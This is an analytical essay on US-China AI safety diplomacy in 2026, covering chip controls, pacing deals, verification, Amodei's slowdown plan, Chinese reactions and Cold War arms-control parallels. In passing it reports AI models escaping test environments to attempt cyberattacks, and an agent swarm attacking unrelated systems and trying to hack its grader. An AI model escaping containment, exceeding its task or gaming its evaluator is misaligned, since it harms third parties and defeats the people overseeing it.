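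Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for more coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must remain under human control. The account does not mention a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the dialogue's next round as set for November.

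It is therefore unconfirmed whether the dialogue met on schedule. Officials may have held a session without publicity or in the last days of November, or they may have counted Shenzhen itself as a session. Trade talks were easier to follow. China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November.

Bessent reported one result. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Later in the interview he described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xinhua's account of the meeting includes neither version.

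If Beijing confirms the agreement, McGuire was too pessimistic in treating nuclear weapons as a unique case. But the two positions may differ little. A general who approves a list of targets chosen by an AI system is "involved", so both armed forces could accept the rule and keep building AI into almost everything they do.

### Chip controls at the negotiating table

Beijing's complaint about chip controls at a safety meeting could have been a pretext or an ordinary grievance, so what it did when Washington kept the controls is more useful evidence.

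If China wanted safety talks only as a route to chips, it should have lost interest when the chip controls stayed in place, or withheld safety commitments until Washington loosened them. It did neither in Lima. In September 2026 it agreed to the incident channel even though it still could not get the best American chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted China's access further, including to chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Three days later Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety.

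Chinese companies have also ordered few of the chips that Washington does allow. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China's effort to develop its own chips. This weakens the case that chips are the purpose of the diplomacy, but doesn't rule it out. Beijing may want only the best chips, or the machines for making them, and may prefer to save the rest of the market for Chinese manufacturers.

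McGuire could reply that Beijing gave up little by making its concessions, and that the earlier dialogue met only once, in Geneva. Chinese officials may indeed have lost interest once they saw that the Americans would not discuss chips. The public accounts don't show which side let that dialogue lapse.

Trump's own agenda in Shenzhen shows that this sort of bargaining is ordinary. Ng reports that Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". It would be odd to conclude from this that his interest in AI guardrails was a pretext for increasing farm exports.

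During the Cold War, American officials suspected that Gorbachev's disarmament proposals were meant to stop Reagan's missile defense program. In 1987 he gave them a more convincing answer than a speech could have when he stopped making limits on that program a condition for a deal and signed the INF Treaty. McGuire does not make this comparison, but Beijing could respond in the same way by accepting a safety agreement that Washington could verify while the chip controls remained in force. It has not faced that choice because neither government has publicly offered such an agreement.

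On this evidence, the complaints about chips look more like ordinary bargaining than proof of bad faith. But they show what Beijing wants most from Washington, and McGuire is right to expect any serious negotiation to return to the subject.

### Why a mutual freeze could leave China in second place

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had recently called for a slowdown, after unreleased models escaped their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks, when the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed a way to get China to agree to pacing in early October 2026. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) starts from the premise that Beijing will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second.

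To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose the best American model scores 100 on some test of ability and the best Chinese model scores 90. If both countries stopped at once, the ten-point gap would last as long as the freeze. If both continued at half speed, the gap would stay at ten points, but a Chinese laboratory that had needed eight months to reach 100 would now need sixteen. But under a shared ceiling of 100, China could keep working until it caught up, and the United States would lose its lead.

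All three arrangements are "mutual", so a government that offers mutual restraint has not yet said which one it means. The country that is ahead will prefer a freeze and the country that is behind will prefer a ceiling, whether or not either fears AI.

Chips complicate this further. McGuire estimates that in 2026 China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms will have. China might still be able to build chip factories during a freeze on models, and could come out of it much better prepared to race. An American official might see that as the trap. But if Washington kept its export controls throughout the freeze, as Amodei proposed, Chinese officials would have good reason to expect to stay in second place permanently.

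A Chinese refusal to freeze AI would not show that Beijing's warnings are insincere. China's leaders could fear losing control of AI but fear even more that a freeze would leave a hostile country with the strongest systems indefinitely. Stalin's government had similar grounds for objecting to the Baruch Plan, though Stalin would probably have refused any plan that stopped him from building a bomb.

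The same reasoning weakens the claim that China is using the talks to slow the United States down. A country in second place should want the leader to stop alone. China can hardly get that from a negotiation, because American officials will demand something in return, most obviously that China stop too. In the public accounts of these meetings, Chinese officials ask for human control, coordination and relief from technology restrictions, but not for an American pause.

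A Chinese offer to freeze both countries' AI at present levels and let inspectors check would be unusually informative. Beijing would be giving up its chance of overtaking the United States, which a government that only wanted an advantage would be unlikely to do. An offer of a shared ceiling at the American level would be much less informative. An American offer of a freeze is likewise weak evidence of American fear, because it would protect the American lead.

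### Making an agreement worth keeping

McGuire expects China to reject serious limits under present conditions, and so do Goldstein and Salib. All three would rely on American pressure to change those conditions.

McGuire considers three options for Washington. It could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope that China keeps its word. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten both governments, as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Washington and Moscow. Or it could apply the "maximum pressure" he recommends, tightening the controls until China was far enough behind to want an agreement and too afraid of superior American models to cheat.

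He says that any agreement made now would be "impossible to verify", but expects better models to make cheating dangerous later. He doesn't explain how those models would find a secret training run, or why today's American lead doesn't help at all. It is also unclear why the United States would limit itself once it was two years ahead, since the lead that made China willing to sign could make Washington less interested.

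The Trump administration is already trying something similar. It tightened chip access and continued to talk in the same week, and Beijing stayed in the talks. But the administration has not said it wants limits on frontier models, so its policy can't show whether pressure would produce them.

Goldstein and Salib propose trading "throttling for pacing", in the words of their title. They want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to obtain a mutual deal. Whatever form the punishment took, it would have to make refusing the deal worse for Beijing than coming second.

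Whether it could work depends on how likely China thinks the punishment is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Beijing values continuing the race at 5 and mutual pacing in second place at 3. Without a threat, it races. Now suppose that the punishment for refusing would cost it 3. If it is certain that Washington would follow through, racing is worth only 2, and it accepts the deal. If it thinks the chance is 50%, racing is worth 3.5, and it refuses. In general:

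value of racing = 5 − 3 × (chance of punishment)

Beijing accepts only if it puts that chance above two-thirds. After it signs, the threat would deter it from racing in secret only if the probability that Washington would both detect the violation and impose the penalty were also above two-thirds, so a threat cannot replace verification.

Real fear of loss of control would make Chinese leaders easier to bargain with. If they were worried enough to value pacing at 4, a one-third chance of punishment would suffice. They might still resist at first, as indifferent leaders might, but they would settle under less pressure.

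Two-thirds may be hard to reach if the punishment would also hurt Americans. Cutting trade, for example, would harm American farmers and consumers, and in 2025 China showed that it could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. The two governments have extended a tariff truce until 10 January 2027, and Trump wants China to buy more. He also opposed global AI rules at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Since he dislikes limits on American AI, he is unlikely to risk much to get limits that bind both countries.

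### Starting with smaller promises

Lonergan, whose aims are more modest, classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary and nonbinding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She compares them with Cold War measures. She writes that the September agreements would not slow AI development or change the balance of power, and nothing in them provides for verification or enforcement.

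That is also why both governments could accept them. Neither has to settle for second place to use a hotline. Lonergan thinks the two countries share a concern about AI in decisions on nuclear weapons, citing a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of miscalculation and escalation. She adds that Beijing thinks of AI risk partly in terms of the Party's own security.

A 1971 Soviet-American agreement is a close precedent for the incident channel. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. A government could want that warning even from an enemy it deeply distrusted.

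EconoTimes reports that public statements do not specify who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's commentary identifies other details the governments need to settle: which incidents countries must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if they don't. The channel would also work only if both sides answered it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between defense ministers, and Beijing declined.

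If it works, the channel could provide better evidence of Chinese intentions than the summits have. Reporting a dangerous failure in one of its own models would embarrass a government and reveal something about what its laboratories can do. A government that cared only about appearances would therefore hide the failure, as the Soviet government hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak by blaming bad meat. Outsiders sometimes discover such incidents, and could then check whether a report had arrived. American officials would face the same test, probably soon, given the recent escapes from American AI laboratories.

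### How each side could check

Abiri points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments' next discussion to cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is a step in that direction, and some promises about testing would be fairly easy to check.

| Promise | How the other country could check it | Main weakness |
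|---|---|---|
| Humans control nuclear weapons | Hardly at all from outside | Command systems are secret |
| Governments report serious incidents | Compare reports with incidents found by other means | Nobody may find a hidden incident |
| Developers test models before release | Repeat the tests on the released model | Says nothing about models kept inside the laboratory |
| Training runs stay below a limit | Count chips, watch power use, inspect computing records | Hidden or rented chips |
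| Researchers stop improving their methods | No reliable way | Ideas need no large building |

Limits on training would matter most for pacing, and computing power is the obvious thing to measure. The largest training runs need many thousands of advanced chips in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town, and few companies make those chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit outlined a system in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would record each training run, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with those records. Other inspectors would track the chip supply so that nobody could secretly assemble a large number.

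This is harder than counting missiles. A developer can spread a training run over several sites, or get more from the same chips with a better algorithm, and the finished model fits on a few disks. Both countries would also worry that inspectors might steal their technology. McGuire's "impossible" is too strong for the largest training runs, which would be difficult to hide completely, but may be close to the truth for smaller ones.

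Export controls both help and hinder verification. While China depends on foreign chips, American officials can estimate from sales records how many it has. But the controls also give Chinese companies a reason to smuggle chips, rent them abroad under other names and build their own, all of which inspectors would have the most trouble counting. A government that declared smuggled chips would be admitting to the smuggling, so an agreement on training limits might have to begin with an amnesty.

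Any inspection would also have to be mutual. American seismologists could work near the Soviet test site in 1986 partly because they only needed to measure tremors from a distance. To check a limit on AI training, Chinese inspectors would need records from inside American data centers, including those that serve the Pentagon.

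## Chinese suspicions of American warnings about AI

China has distrusted safety proposals from stronger countries before. In the 1960s the first nuclear powers wrote rules that would have made it harder for China to build a bomb, and Beijing concluded that this was their purpose. Declassified American records show that it was partly right. In September 2026 Chinese state media made a similar accusation against Amodei, who wanted to slow AI down and keep advanced chips away from China.

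### The test ban of 1963

In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. On 31 July the Chinese government denounced their Partial Test Ban Treaty as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". It argued that the three powers were protecting a nuclear monopoly, because the treaty let them keep building bombs and testing them underground while restricting the countries they threatened. It proposed a world conference to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons.

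China was about 15 months from its first nuclear test, while the three powers had already carried out more than 500, most of them above ground. Underground tests are more expensive and harder for a beginner, so the treaty was a much greater burden on a newcomer than on the governments that wrote it.

The Soviet Union had also once denied China technology on arms control grounds. In 1957 it promised to give China a sample atomic bomb. It withdrew the promise by letter in June 1959, citing its test ban talks with Washington and London. Chinese scientists named their first bomb "596", after the year and month of the letter.

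President Kennedy did hope the talks would hold China back. In July 1963 he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. But Kennedy also feared the arms race, and the public feared radioactive fallout, which was getting into milk. The treaty greatly reduced fallout. Beijing was right about one American motive but treated it as the only one. Some American critics now do much the same with China's complaints about chips.

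### No first use and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The same day, it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons and proposed a summit of all countries to abolish them. It also repeated Mao Zedong's statement that the atomic bomb was a "paper tiger".

China gave up little when it promised in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first. It had tested a single device and had no missile that could carry one to the United States, so striking first would have been suicidal. Its later conduct is better evidence that it meant the promise. For decades it kept a few hundred warheads or fewer, and it is thought to have stored most of them apart from their missiles, which makes a surprise attack harder. That evidence has weakened as China's stockpile has grown, by the Pentagon's estimates, from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than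 600 in 2024.

China also rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Beijing considered it discriminatory, although the treaty recognized China as a nuclear power because it had tested a bomb before 1967. China joined only in March 1992, when its arsenal was secure and it had more to gain from preventing other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

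China's decision to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is harder to explain by self-interest alone. It signed in September 1996, two months after its last announced test. China had carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a permanent halt would leave Chinese weapon designers with far less data than American ones. But China finished a final series of tests before signing. It has never ratified the treaty, though neither has the United States, and American officials have since questioned whether China has stopped testing completely.

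China refused nuclear limits in 1963, when they could have kept it from becoming a nuclear power, and accepted some after it had become one. If its leaders think about AI in the same way, they will resist a freeze while China is behind, however dangerous they think the technology is.

### Arms control as a struggle

The Chinese military strategists McGuire describes see arms control as a struggle and blame concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. They can point to the INF Treaty, under which Moscow destroyed 1,846 missiles and Washington 846, and to the Soviet Union's collapse four years after signing it. But building those missiles had strained the Soviet economy far more than destroying them did, and the collapse had other causes, including a failing economy and the independence movements in the republics.

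The official Chinese position is milder. In a 1998 white paper on defense, the government wrote that disarmament should not become a tool for strong nations to control weak ones, but it did not reject arms control itself.

In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026, a participant in unofficial U.S.-China talks reports a related theory. Some Chinese observers believe Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and relies on pressure when the lead is overwhelming. The theory fits 2026 fairly well, but not the early Cold War. Washington offered the Baruch Plan when it had the only atomic bombs, and it negotiated the 1963 treaty with a large lead over Moscow.

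The same participant cites the test ban as a case where a shock pushed governments to adopt useful rules. Beijing said nearly the opposite about the ban in 1963.

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

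His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

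He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research.

The terms on China were much less friendly. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. He also wanted action against distillation. He believed these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, People's Daily, 2026).

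The restrictions are part of how the plan works. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Suppose the lead is seven months, Epoch AI's average. If American laboratories slowed down by 12 months and China kept going, China would finish five months ahead. If export controls also delayed China by 12 months, the United States would keep its seven-month lead. Unless China agrees to slow down too, any time for safety beyond the existing lead has to come from delaying China.

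A Chinese reader could object to that without suspecting a hidden motive, because Amodei wrote openly that the time could be gained "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) praised the incident channel that Trump and Xi had agreed on in September, but still summed up his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

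### The reaction in China

The best-known official response came from Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, who answered a question about the essay on 14 September. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. He also said all parties should work together on AI.

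It is not clear whether Guo meant fear of China or fear of AI. According to *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026), the reporter had asked about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security, so Guo may have been rejecting only fear of China. But *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the same newspaper, presents his words as a response to the slowdown debate. His statement is therefore weaker evidence that Beijing dismisses the dangers of AI than the word "fearmongering" suggests.

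Reports also disagree about what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan writes that the ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". ABC News and ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) instead connect the ministry's criticism to an advisory in which three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. The second version is more plausible, since a ministry has more reason to answer three government agencies than a chief executive's blog. The minister of state security also published his essay on AI risks that weekend, but he was not replying to Amodei.

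Global Times went much further than the foreign ministry. It followed its "Cold War playbook" editorial of 13 September with several days of interviews with Chinese experts.

| Expert | Position | Main accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang Ligang | Telecom and technology commentator | Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down |
| Liu Shaoshan | Robotics director at a Shenzhen institute; former colleague of Amodei | Companies exaggerate AI's danger to gain importance and raise their valuations |
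| Xiao Qian | Scholar of AI governance, Tsinghua University | Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models |
| Ma Jihua | Telecom industry analyst | Companies want others to slow down while they keep running |
| Zhang Xiaorong | Director of a Beijing technology institute | The leaders are turning a temporary lead into permanent rules |
| Liu Dian | Researcher, Fudan University | Audits and tests would burden small companies more than large ones |

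The newspaper chose these people, so the list is a poor guide to how common each opinion is in China. It also took much of its argument from abroad. It cited the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote that Amodei wanted to concentrate power in Anthropic, and the former White House official David Sacks, who called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. It quoted an article in The Atlantic describing the views of skeptics and supporters of faster AI development. ChinaTechNews's summary attributed these views to the magazine itself.

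The weakest argument appeared in Qi's article of 16 September. House Speaker Mike Johnson had just rejected a moratorium on AI because the United States would lose its edge over China. Ma and other experts said that Johnson's refusal to stop and the companies' call to slow down both served to contain China. If both positions prove hostility, nothing an American could say about the speed of AI would count against the theory. John Foster Dulles made the same mistake about Soviet concessions, and Americans make it when they take both China's warnings about AI and its silence as evidence of a ploy.

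### Chinese scholars who take the risks seriously

In May 2026, four months before she criticized Amodei, Xiao Qian warned of AI risks that cross borders, including terrorists and criminals gaining the ability to attack computer systems or misuse biology, and one country mistaking another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. She called a sweeping agreement between China and the United States "unrealistic" and proposed narrower work, such as exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about incidents. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter, collects her views and those of several colleagues.

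Xiao can believe, without contradiction, both that AI may cause a disaster and that Amodei's remedy suits Anthropic. But an American official who read only her September comments might conclude that she thinks the danger is invented.

Others in the collection were more specific about loss of control. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wanted the two governments to assess the risk of losing control of AI agents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed loss of control as a subject for cooperation, but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, although the minister of state security did not include it in his list of six risks in September.

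Even China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety, a phrase Amodei has used for years to describe Anthropic's strategy.

These scholars had good reason to sound cooperative, because they published around Trump's visit to Beijing, when the government wanted a dialogue. In September, however, state media wanted critics. Chinese experts probably adjusted their emphasis to the occasion, as experts elsewhere do, but the narrow measures Xiao favored did not depend on trusting Amodei.

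According to Geopolitechs, Chinese experts worry that joint testing of AI models could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies. Inspectors might learn too little from questioning a finished model, but access to its code and training data would tell them too much. Many Chinese observers also doubt that an American promise would survive the next election. Others ask why the United States does not regulate its own laboratories first if it is truly worried.

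That last demand is a fair test, and Amodei's first step partly meets it, because it binds Anthropic whether or not China acts.

### Evidence for the suspicion

Amodei has said he wants to hold China back, and he wanted this before he called for a slowdown. In December 2025 Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Communist Party close the gap. Chhabra (2025) added that Anthropic refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world. He had also co-led the American delegation in Geneva in 2024, so a Chinese diplomat who met him there could easily conclude that the American government and Anthropic wanted the same thing.

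In January 2026 Amodei compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Sounds Alarm*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports from June that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Some American commentary must also sound threatening in Beijing. Smith (2026) argued in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Americans needed to make China "properly scared".

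But Washington and Anthropic were not acting together. In June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. In September, Trump dismissed the dangers Amodei described. If the warning had been an American government plot to slow China, the president would hardly have attacked it in public.

The suspicion of a commercial motive is harder to dismiss. Karpf (2026), an American critic of technology executives, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and spoke of a possible market of $30 trillion. Global Times noted that Amodei's essay came out a day after news of a plan to raise $100 billion. Zhang told the newspaper that "responsible leadership" would be a convenient explanation if revenue growth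 weakened.

Anthropic also had reason to fear competition from Chinese developers, whose open models are cheap and used by American companies. Any measure that kept those developers from getting chips or copying American models would probably bring Anthropic customers, whether or not it improved safety.

The date of the share sale is weaker evidence. A company seeking investors has a reason to present its technology as powerful, but telling them that it might cause a catastrophe and should be slowed could also lower the share price. The newspaper also listed Anthropic's computing deals, including $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale. That list has the same weakness as Owen's contrast between China's data centers and its scholars' warnings, because people may build what they fear. Amodei gives one reason for doing so when he writes that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian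 powers.

### Evidence against the suspicion

Global Times wrote on 18 September that a company would act accordingly if it truly believed AI should slow down, which is a sensible test. Anthropic had by then promised to admit evaluators but had not announced a slowdown of its own.

According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic had decided by 30 November to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and began working with embedded evaluators.

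The delay is the more convincing of the two measures. Anthropic could lose its lead in six weeks, because several companies release new models within weeks of each other, and a company that cared only about binding its competitors would have waited for a law. The 14-day pause is a smaller sacrifice, and much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Parekh adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors apparently did not expect the measures to hurt much, or thought new rules would hurt competitors more.

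No sacrifice by Anthropic would reassure Beijing about chips, because a sacrifice can show that Amodei fears AI without showing that he would treat China fairly.

His warnings also predate his company's success. In 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded and six before the first broad chip controls, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how machine learning systems could cause accidents. Protecting a lead could not have been his motive, because he did not have one. However, the paper did not call for a slowdown, just as China's early interest in global governance did not amount to fear of losing control.

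Amodei's change of position has two possible explanations. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. A skeptic would answer that Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023 and ahead of it in 2026, so a pause had come to suit its interests. Both explanations fit the dates, but the skeptic's does less to explain why Altman and Musk supported the proposal, since their companies were behind and a slowdown might have kept them there.

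Anthropic's own staff provide some further evidence that the warnings are sincere. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In a post quoted by Smith, he wrote that his colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt". His statement is hard to explain as advertising for a company he had just left and was attacking. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10% and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

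More than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories also signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief. Most of them presumably benefit when their companies do, so they are not independent.

People outside the companies have less to gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, speaks for the AI Futures Project, a research group that thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, because it believes that many years of slowdown are necessary and that the American lead is far too short to provide them. A pause would hurt Anthropic much more than the plan Amodei prefers, so these critics are clearly not arguing on the company's behalf.

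The best evidence against the Chinese suspicion is that Chinese scientists have raised the same concern. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Yao had no Anthropic shares to sell and no wish to keep chips from China, and he agreed to this two and a half years before Amodei gave self-improving AI as his main reason to slow down.

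Suspicion of Amodei's plan is therefore well founded, because he wants to preserve an American lead and his company could profit from his proposals. There is little basis for suspecting his fear, though, since Chinese scientists described the same danger before he did.

### Why Beijing turned the proposal down

If Beijing's main aim were to slow American AI, September would have been an unusual opportunity. Leavy (2026) called Anthropic's AI slowdown plan "a gift to China", but Chinese state media attacked it as containment. They were describing different parts of the plan, since an American slowdown alone would help China catch up and tighter chip controls alone would hold it back.

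The obvious rival explanation is that no Chinese government could have welcomed an essay that asked for both safety cooperation and chip restrictions. A spokesman who praised it would have seemed to accept the restrictions and the claim that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, made this point about Amodei's language. In ABC News's report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would even look like if Washington also restricted China's computing power.

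This explains why Beijing did not accept the package, but not why state media attacked the slowdown itself. Diplomats often welcome one part of a proposal and reject another. Guo could have said that China welcomed American companies' attention to safety but firmly opposed the chip restrictions. That answer would have conceded nothing and given American supporters of a slowdown something to quote. Global Times could have attacked only the restrictions. Instead, it told its English-language readers that no company would really slow down and that the companies were exaggerating the danger.

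Xi agreed to the incident channel later that month despite the chip restrictions. But Beijing could not easily endorse a plan that made American restraint conditional on those restrictions.

A more suspicious reader could argue that Beijing attacked the slowdown to help it. Trump had claimed that only China was happy about the opposition to AI, so Chinese praise might have ruined Amodei's chances in Washington. Reactive devaluation makes this possible. But silence would have served the same purpose with less risk, and the claim can't be tested if both praise and criticism count as support for a slowdown.

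How much Beijing's attack on Amodei's proposal reveals about its aims depends on the chip restrictions, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that slowing American AI is Beijing's main aim. With the restrictions included, a government with that aim might attack the proposal 60% of the time, and a government without that aim 80% of the time. Beijing's attack then lowers the observer's estimate from 40% to 33%. Without the restrictions, the rates might be 10% and 40%, and an attack would have lowered the estimate to 14%.

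Beijing's reaction is therefore only modest evidence against the slowdown claim. It is even weaker evidence about whether Chinese leaders fear AI, because frightened leaders might also refuse a plan designed to keep their country behind.

Beijing has not yet had to respond to an American slowdown that comes without conditions about chips. Lifland's group wants the United States to pause first, partly to "signal seriousness to China". A Chinese government that only wanted to catch up would praise such a pause and keep building, but one that feared the same catastrophe would have a reason to offer limits of its own and could no longer say that the Americans wanted only others to stop.

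## Covert influence: the nuclear freeze and the data center protests

Some American critics think that besides conducting public diplomacy, Beijing is secretly stirring up opposition to AI data centers inside the United States. President Reagan made a similar accusation in 1982, when he said foreign agents had helped create the American movement for a nuclear freeze. The House Intelligence Committee and the FBI looked into Soviet involvement.

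An accusation of covert influence can mean that people working for a rival tried to sway a debate while hiding who they were, that they reached an audience, or that they changed opinion or policy. Investigators can often prove an attempt from intercepted instructions or account records. Proving an effect is much harder, because they would need to know what the public would have thought anyway.

### Reagan's accusation

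In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which urged the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. As Lovely (2026) recounts in *Freeze AI!*, a freeze proposition won 59% of the vote that year in Massachusetts districts that Reagan carried. Similar measures then passed almost everywhere they appeared, in votes covering about a third of the American electorate. On 12 June 1982 an estimated 500,000 to a million people marched for disarmament in New York.

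Reagan attacked the movement in a speech on 4 October, excerpted in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*. He said that people who wanted "the weakening of America" had inspired it and were manipulating its honest supporters. When a reporter asked him for evidence on 11 November, Reagan (1982) replied in *The President's News Conference* that there was "plenty of evidence" and that foreign agents had helped to "instigate" and "create" the movement. He added that the overwhelming majority of its supporters were sincere. He also said that a freeze would suit the Soviet Union because it was ahead.

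The White House offered little evidence for this. The next day, Reagan's spokesman read reporters a list of government reports and magazine articles, according to papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982). The television reporter Robert Hager found that the government reports did not discuss Soviet involvement in the American freeze movement. The Associated Press concluded that Reagan had apparently relied on allegations about Western Europe and on an article in one of his favorite magazines (The Michigan Daily's *Reader's Digest source of Reagan claim* (1982)). That article, Barron's *The KGB's Magical War for "Peace"*, called most freeze supporters patriotic and sensible but described the movement as "penetrated, manipulated and distorted".

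Forsberg answered the article in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. She found only three specific allegations in it:

- The campaign held its founding conference a month after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, mentioned a freeze in a speech. Forsberg replied that she had published her call almost a year before the conference, and that no official Soviet statement had endorsed a freeze as broad as hers.
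- Two Soviet guests attended the conference. Organizers had invited them to explain publicly how Moscow might respond to a freeze. They were unenthusiastic and urged the United States to ratify an existing treaty, SALT II, instead.
- A prominent freeze campaigner went to the first meeting of a pro-Soviet group. Forsberg said he stayed two hours, to make sure that his own organization was not involved.

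Her dates make it unlikely that Moscow created the movement, though Moscow could still have tried to steer it later.

### What the FBI found

The Soviet Union did try to influence the American peace movement covertly. The House Intelligence Committee held closed hearings on Soviet covert action on 13 and 14 July 1982 and released most of the testimony late that year. Edward O'Malley, the head of the FBI's intelligence division, told the committee that KGB officers had asked their contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. The KGB also secretly passed money to the American Communist Party. Party members held the main posts in the US Peace Council, the American branch of the World Peace Council, which had grown out of the movement behind the Stockholm Appeal.

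Members of these organizations helped plan the June march. But O'Malley put attendance at about 500,000 and said he "would not attribute the large turnout" to them. According to Time's *The KGB*, he also said the KGB had not "significantly" manipulated the American movement.

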